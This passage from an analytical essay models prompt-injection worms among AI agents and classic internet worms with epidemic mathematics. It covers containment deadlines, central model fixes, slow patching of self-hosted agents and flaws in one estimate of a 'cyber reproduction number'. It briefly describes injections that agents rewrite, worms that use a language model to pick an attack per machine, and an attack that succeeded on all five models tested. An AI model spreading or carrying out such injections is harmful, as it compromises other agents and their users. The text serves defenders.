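| Doubling time | After one minute | After one hour | After one day | After one week | Longest delay for 1,000 infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 640 | every vulnerable host | every vulnerable host | every vulnerable host | 66 seconds |
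| 1 hour | 10 | 20 | up to 168 million | every vulnerable host | 6.6 hours |
| 3 days | 10 | 10 | 13 | 50 | 20 days |

Acting an hour sooner halves an outbreak that doubles hourly, but reduces one that doubles every three days by only 1%. The delay before acting includes the time to detect the outbreak, decide what to do and carry it out.

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues worked out what automatic containment would need to achieve. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable hosts and ten scans per second from each infected host. They counted containment as successful if, with 95% certainty, the worm infected at most 1% of vulnerable hosts within 24 hours.

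"Internet Quarantine" compares two ways of containing a simulated outbreak of the Code Red worm. Blacklisting, which blocks each infected machine's address, had to start within 20 minutes of that machine's infection. Content filtering, which recognises the worm itself, had to start within two hours of the beginning of the outbreak.

The blacklist limit follows from R. An infected host making ten scans per second finds a vulnerable one about every 20 minutes, so R is below 1 if the blacklist blocks each host sooner than that. A content filter needs only one sample of the worm and then blocks every copy, including those on machines nobody has identified yet.

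That advantage disappears if every copy looks different. Moore and colleagues note that a filter would then need a separate signature for each infected host, so it would work no better than a blacklist. This is a serious problem when agents rewrite prompt injections, or when worms use a language model to choose a new attack for each machine.

Faster worms leave defenders much less time to respond. Against a worm that makes 1,000 scans per second, even a content filter must act within about two minutes. Slammer scanned faster but had fewer targets, so it grew at nearly the same rate.

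These limits assume that every network takes part and receives the warning at once. Moore and colleagues also simulated partial coverage, using a map of 11,582 networks and the hosts that Code Red had infected. With a two-hour reaction time, filters at the edges of 75% of customer networks still let the worm reach over a quarter of vulnerable hosts. Filters in the 40 largest networks kept that share below 5%. Those networks carry traffic for many others, although they need not contain many vulnerable machines.

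Even with filtering by the 100 largest networks, a worm that made 100 scans per second infected at least 18% of vulnerable hosts, however quickly the networks reacted. Their filters covered 98.9% of the paths between vulnerable hosts. If the unfiltered 1.1% were spread evenly, infections would still double about every two hours, because infected hosts were never cleaned in the simulation.

Chance also affects how far a worm spreads. In 100 simulations, the worm infected 55% of hosts on average after four hours, but about 80% in a run at the 95th percentile, so a containment system designed for the average outbreak would often fail. Runs of Zou and colleagues' simulation never differed by more than 0.23% of the population. They started with ten infected hosts and initially had every host try a new target at fixed intervals, which removed most of the early random variation.

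### One update for every user

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can replace the model or add a filter for all its users at once, whereas vaccination campaigns reach people one at a time. If the fix works, the immune fraction f immediately rises to the company's share of all agents.

A fix from one company may not be enough to end the growth. Suppose R0 is 4.2 and the company runs 60% of agents. After a perfect fix, R is still 1.7 under homogeneous mixing, so the infection continues to spread among the other 40%. If those agents mostly contact one another, R is higher. The company also cannot change copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. Updating the model does not remove injections from old files either, and these can reinfect any agent that the fix does not protect.

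Shared software makes a central fix possible, but it also makes many users vulnerable to the same attack. If five equally common models were each vulnerable to a different injection, any one injection could infect only a fifth of agents, and an R0 of 4.2 would fall to 0.84. Real differences between models offer less protection. For example, the attack in *AgentWorm* worked on all five models tested.

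Shared update channels carry their own risk, as CrowdStrike's faulty file showed, and so do add-ons. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) describes malicious add-ons that attackers published in January 2026 for n8n, a program that connects AI models to other software. At least eight of the add-ons stole login details.

### How quickly fixes reach self-hosted agents

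People who run their own agents usually have to install updates themselves. Techzine reported that OpenClaw fixed three serious flaws in a version released on 29 January 2026, but that most copies found online were older versions. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates the public disclosure of one of the flaws to 3 February.

On 9 February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a scan that found exposed OpenClaw control panels at 28,663 internet addresses and classified 63% of observed deployments as exploitable. The scan flagged 12,812 copies as vulnerable to remote takeover, which is 45% of the addresses, so the 63% must have a different base. The security company Strobes found that 22% of panels had the product name introduced with the fixes in their page title. A page title is weaker evidence than a version number, but both figures suggest that many owners had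 not updated.

The internet-scanning company Censys could read the version number on 89% of 113,926 n8n servers exposed to the internet, according to Hinton. Of those, 76% ran a release with at least one critical flaw, and the median server was about four months out of date. These servers may be less well maintained than ones that aren't exposed.

Disclosure and attacks speed up patching. Censys also tracked Cleo, a file-transfer product, and found that a median of 1.9% of returning servers upgraded each month before late October 2024. The rate rose to 38.4% after a critical flaw became public. If these rates applied each month to the servers not yet upgraded, protecting 76% would take more than six years at the first rate and three months at the second. An infection that doubles every three days would double about 30 times in those three months.

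Some machines never get patched. Across four products, including Cleo, the share of servers running the oldest versions changed by about one percentage point or less in two and a half years. New installations also add potential targets. Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 preview* (2026) reports about 183,000 addresses exposing AI tools in October 2025 and over 294,000 nine months later. It does not give the number that are vulnerable.

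A server that disappears has not necessarily been cleaned. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a scan of servers that give AI agents access to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard. Within three days, 193 of the 464 servers had disappeared, 184 of them through routine recycling. A replacement started from the same template has the same flaw.

Protection can also be temporary. Attackers' AI agents found a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, in 11 minutes, Amazon told Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*. This was not a worm, but a worm that could find new flaws would make patched hosts susceptible again. If hosts lose immunity at rate ν, the SIR model settles at

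i = (1 − 1/R0)·ν/(γ + ν)

With R0 = 4.2, infections lasting five days and patches protecting for an average of 60 days, about 6% of hosts would be infected at any time.

### Estimating R from security logs

A company would like to know whether its own defences keep R below 1. In 2026, Carpenter, in *Cyber Power Through Propagation Control*, proposed estimating a "cyber reproduction number" from records that security teams already keep. The model adds two groups to SIR: exposed hosts, which an attacker has entered but not yet used to spread, and quarantined hosts. Its formula is

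R0 = β/(γ + ρ)

where γ is the rate at which the team isolates infectious hosts and ρ the rate at which it repairs them. The proposal is theoretical and includes no empirical test.

The paper's most useful feature is that it gives a range for R0. If the whole range is above 1 or below 1, a team doesn't need a precise value to tell whether the incident will spread. The paper also divides isolation time into detection, decision and execution, so a team can see where it loses the most time. But the method for estimating R0 has three errors that could put the estimate on the wrong side of 1.

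The first concerns β. In the formula, β is the number of infections per unit of time, but Carpenter estimates it as successful infections divided by attempts. Suppose infected machines are active for a combined 75 hours, make 1,500 attempts and infect 60 others, while the team isolates 15. The success rate is 0.04 per attempt, and γ is 15/75, or 0.2 per hour. If we ignore repairs, Carpenter's method gives R0 = 0.04/0.2 = 0.2. With time measured in minutes, it gives R0 = 12 for the same incident. The correct transmission rate is 60/75, or 0.8 per hour, so R is 0.8/0.2 = 4 in any unit of time.

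The second error is in ρ, which Carpenter measures from isolation to repair. An isolated machine no longer infects others, so its repair time should not affect R0. If repairs took ten hours, including ρ = 0.1 per hour would lower the estimate of R0 from the correct value of 4 to 2.7 and make the network look safer than it is.

The third is the correction for incomplete logs. If the logs miss some failed attempts, the true success rate is lower than the observed one, but Carpenter's correction raises the estimate. The correction would make sense if the logs missed successful infections instead.

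Carpenter also describes R0 as a property of the company's environment that does not depend on the attacker. That cannot be right in general, because *AgentWorm*'s success rate varied with the route of infection even when the target model stayed the same. The formula also assumes homogeneous mixing, which Carpenter criticises in earlier models. Carpenter leaves a version for uneven networks to future work.

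A team that wanted to try a corrected version would need the following data.

| Data | Use |
|---|---|
| Times when each host started and stopped spreading the infection, including hosts still active | Total infectious time and γ |
| Source and target of each successful infection | β, R and the dispersion κ |
| Failed attempts | Separating the contact rate from the chance of success |
| Software or model version of every reachable host, by date | The susceptible fraction s |
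| Logins, messages and shared files | Testing whether mixing is homogeneous |
| The share of planted test infections that the logs recorded | Correcting for missed infections |

For AI agents, the records must also include what each agent read, saved and wrote. The team could then estimate R from the first part of each incident and check whether the estimate correctly predicted a rise or fall in infections in the next part. This check would require records from several incidents, including ones that died out early.
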